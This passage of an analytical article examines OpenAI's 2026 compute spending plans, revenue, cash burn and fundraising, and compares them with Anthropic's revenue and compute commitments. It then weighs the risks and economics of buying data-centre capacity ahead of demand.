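Friar cited the Jevons paradox to argue that efficiency might not reduce the need for data centres. When a resource becomes cheaper to use, people may use so much more of it that total consumption rises. It matters how much usage rises, because after the 80% price cut customers have to use five times as much of Luna to keep its revenue level, whereas for Terra a 25% increase is enough. Friar reported that people use ChatGPT more the longer they have it, but she gave no figures for how usage responds to price.

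The change of emphasis did not come with a smaller plan. OpenAI raised its forecast for spending on compute that same July.

### The plan in December 2026

OpenAI told investors in February 2026 that it aimed to spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030. The figure rose to $750 billion in July, according to *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* (Hess, 2026). An internal presentation from the same month gave about $856 billion for 2026 to 2030, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026). That figure covers infrastructure as well as computing power, so a wider definition may account for part of the 43% increase since February.

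In the July presentation, OpenAI forecast revenue of $350 billion in 2030, up from about $36 billion in 2026. That requires growth of about 77% a year for four years. At that rate, revenue from 2026 through 2030 would total about $760 billion, less than the planned spending on compute and infrastructure alone. With growth of 60% a year, the total would be about $190 billion lower, and revenue in 2030 would be $236 billion.

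OpenAI expected to spend $278 billion more cash than it generated over the period, down from the $305 billion it had forecast in May, even though the compute figure had risen. Stan attributes the drop to OpenAI's partners, who finance much of the construction.

By early December OpenAI expected to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027. According to Huxiu, the 2026 figure was 80% higher than OpenAI had expected at the start of the year. In October there had been reports that annualized revenue would reach $70 billion or more by the end of the year, but two months later it was still near $50 billion.

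Revenue growth is hard to measure because OpenAI has not published how it calculates revenue. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, describes annualized revenue as a mixture of current subscriptions and a projection of what customers will pay for usage. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, cites a *Financial Times* report that the $50 billion at the end of September was 77% more than a year before. This would put the figure for autumn 2025 at about $28 billion, well above the "$20B+" that Friar gave for 2025, so the two numbers probably measure different things.

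Investors were also becoming more cautious. In September OpenAI set out to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. Dina's *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* (2026) reports that the company had cut its target to about $20 billion by the end of October. It later settled for a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Deutscher reports that investors paid in $11 billion on 6 November. Six days later, 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) cited a figure of $15 billion from CNBC. But Faisal's *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (2026) reports that the *Financial Times* still put the total at about $11 billion in December. OpenAI had given investors more time to commit, and one financial adviser said that not a single wealthy client was interested.

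OpenAI could manage without the missing $9 billion. Its new valuation was 47% higher than the one in March, and it had more than $130 billion in cash, enough for almost three years at the 2026 rate. However, that cash could not cover all of its compute commitments, which came to about $750 billion through the end of the decade, according to 박 (2026), in *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아*.

### Anthropic's smaller bet

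Anthropic's founders, including Dario Amodei, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Tom Brown and Jack Clark, helped develop the theory at OpenAI. They agree with OpenAI that compute matters a great deal, but the two companies have disagreed about how much to buy in advance.

In April 2026 OpenAI sent its investors a memo with the subject line "Compute is the ballgame". According to taekim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, OpenAI estimated that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2025 and would have 3 to 4 by the end of 2026 and 7 to 8 by the end of 2027. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 and planned to have 30 by 2030. It expected to reach the low double digits of gigawatts within a year, according to Quartz (2026). OpenAI told investors that its lead was growing and that compute now limited what each company could offer.

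| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity in 2025 | 1.9 gigawatts | 1.4 gigawatts (OpenAI's estimate) |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | about $10 billion | about $17 billion |
| Compute commitments, summer 2026 | over $665 billion | $517 billion signed in 11 months |
| Value, early December 2026 | $1.25 trillion | about $2.2 trillion |

The revenue figures come from Huxiu, which puts Anthropic's at 1.7 times OpenAI's. Deutscher gives OpenAI's commitments, citing The Information. The figure for Anthropic's commitments comes from a headline linked in 鲍 and 张's *OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元*. Anthropic's value is estimated from its $1.5 trillion valuation when it went public in November and the 45% rise in its shares by 4 December. OpenAI's value is a price agreed privately with investors, so the two values are not strictly comparable.

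Anthropic's growth is hard to reconcile with Friar's claim that revenue tracks compute. Its annualized revenue more than tripled in just over three months, from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion in early April, while OpenAI estimated that Anthropic's capacity would grow less than threefold in all of 2026. Even if Anthropic already had 4 gigawatts in the third quarter, it was earning about $17 billion a year per gigawatt, compared with OpenAI's $10.5 billion in 2025.

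Part of the difference is that Anthropic sells mainly to businesses and paying subscribers, while OpenAI also serves hundreds of millions of people free. OpenAI argued in the memo that having more compute let it do this. Free service may be good for the public and may pay off later through advertising, but it means OpenAI earns less per gigawatt in the meantime. Landymore reports that OpenAI's operating loss in a single quarter, $13.5 billion, was more than Anthropic's total operating losses since its founding.

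OpenAI's larger supply of compute has not given it a clear lead in models either. Most of Anthropic's frontier models seem to have taken far less training compute than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. One early tester of GPT-6.2 praised its ability to operate a computer but did not recommend it over Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for coding. But in August, Friar reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had set a record on an index of coding agents while using 54% fewer output tokens than another leading model. These are only a few comparisons, and OpenAI chose the last one, but they don't suggest that the company with more compute always has the better model.

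Anthropic may not have had enough computing power. In April, taekim, who supports OpenAI's approach, wrote that Anthropic's Claude often became unusable because too many people wanted it. Anthropic might have grown faster with more chips, and it soon tried to get them. It planned to spend $50 billion on data centres in the United States and arranged for about 3.5 gigawatts of capacity through Google and Broadcom from 2027, according to The Edge Singapore. By September it had narrowed the gap with OpenAI, signing commitments on a similar scale. Anthropic placed many of its orders after it had seen the demand.

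### Buying ahead of demand

Waiting for demand is risky because data centres take years to plan and build. Suppose construction takes two years. A company that expects demand to triple every year has to order enough now to reach nine times its present capacity. If demand only doubles each year, the company will need only four times its present capacity, and five-ninths of its capacity will stand idle. If it orders for doubling and demand triples, it will have to turn away five-ninths of its customers' work.

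By a rough calculation, building too much capacity costs OpenAI more than building too little. PitchBook (2026), a financial research company, puts OpenAI's gross margin at 33%, and the calculation makes the simplifying assumption that the other 67 cents of each dollar of sales pays for capacity. Enough extra capacity for one dollar of sales then earns 33 cents if customers use it and loses 67 cents if they don't, so it is worth buying only if the chance that they will use it is above 67%. On this calculation, OpenAI should build less than it expects to need.

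If OpenAI can recover half the cost of idle chips, by renting them out or using them for research worth that much, the break-even chance falls to about 50%. It falls further if customers who can't get access leave for a competitor and don't return. A company that believes more compute reliably produces better models will see little risk in spare capacity, because it can always use it to train models. The case for buying early therefore depends on the same claim Altman made about returns, which he didn't measure.

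Shortages strengthen the case. Nvidia's chief executive said in 2026 that supply of its products met only about 70% of demand, according to 鲍 and 张. While the shortage lasts, a company with spare chips should easily rent them out, and one that orders late may get none. taekim cites data from OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to different models, showing that total token use rose 15-fold in a year.

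The main argument against buying compute early is that the costs are more certain than the revenue. PitchBook (2026) describes OpenAI's infrastructure obligations as fixed and its revenue as variable, a mismatch that is manageable while growth accelerates and "existential when it does not". PitchBook forecast that in 2028 OpenAI would have committed compute costs of $80 billion and revenue of about $62 billion. The revenue forecast already looks too low, since OpenAI's revenue was close to $50 billion a year by autumn 2026, but its planned spending has also risen far beyond the forecast.

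Early buyers also pay more for each operation. If chips keep improving at the rate Epoch AI estimates, a company that buys two years later gets about 2.2 times as much computing for its money. Better algorithms and cheaper serving, like those Friar described in July, also reduce how much computing it needs.

Amodei has publicly argued for caution. In December 2025 he said that some companies were "YOLO-ing", or taking reckless risks, and two months later he said that some seemed not to have "written down the spreadsheet". He was criticising competitors, and Anthropic's large orders since then suggest that he may also have underestimated demand.

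Friar responds that OpenAI commits capital in stages, as it sees evidence of demand, and keeps flexibility in its contracts. PitchBook contradicts this, describing the obligations as fixed. Outsiders can't tell which account is closer to the truth without seeing the contracts. Even estimates of the contracts' total value vary, from the $665 billion reported by The Information to PitchBook's $1.2 trillion.

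OpenAI's flexibility also increases the risk to its partners. CoreWeave, which rents out data centres full of AI chips, had about $104 billion of orders at the end of June and financed its expansion mainly with debt, advance payments and new shares. Its shares fell 12% on 4 December, the day after the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's revenue had stalled.
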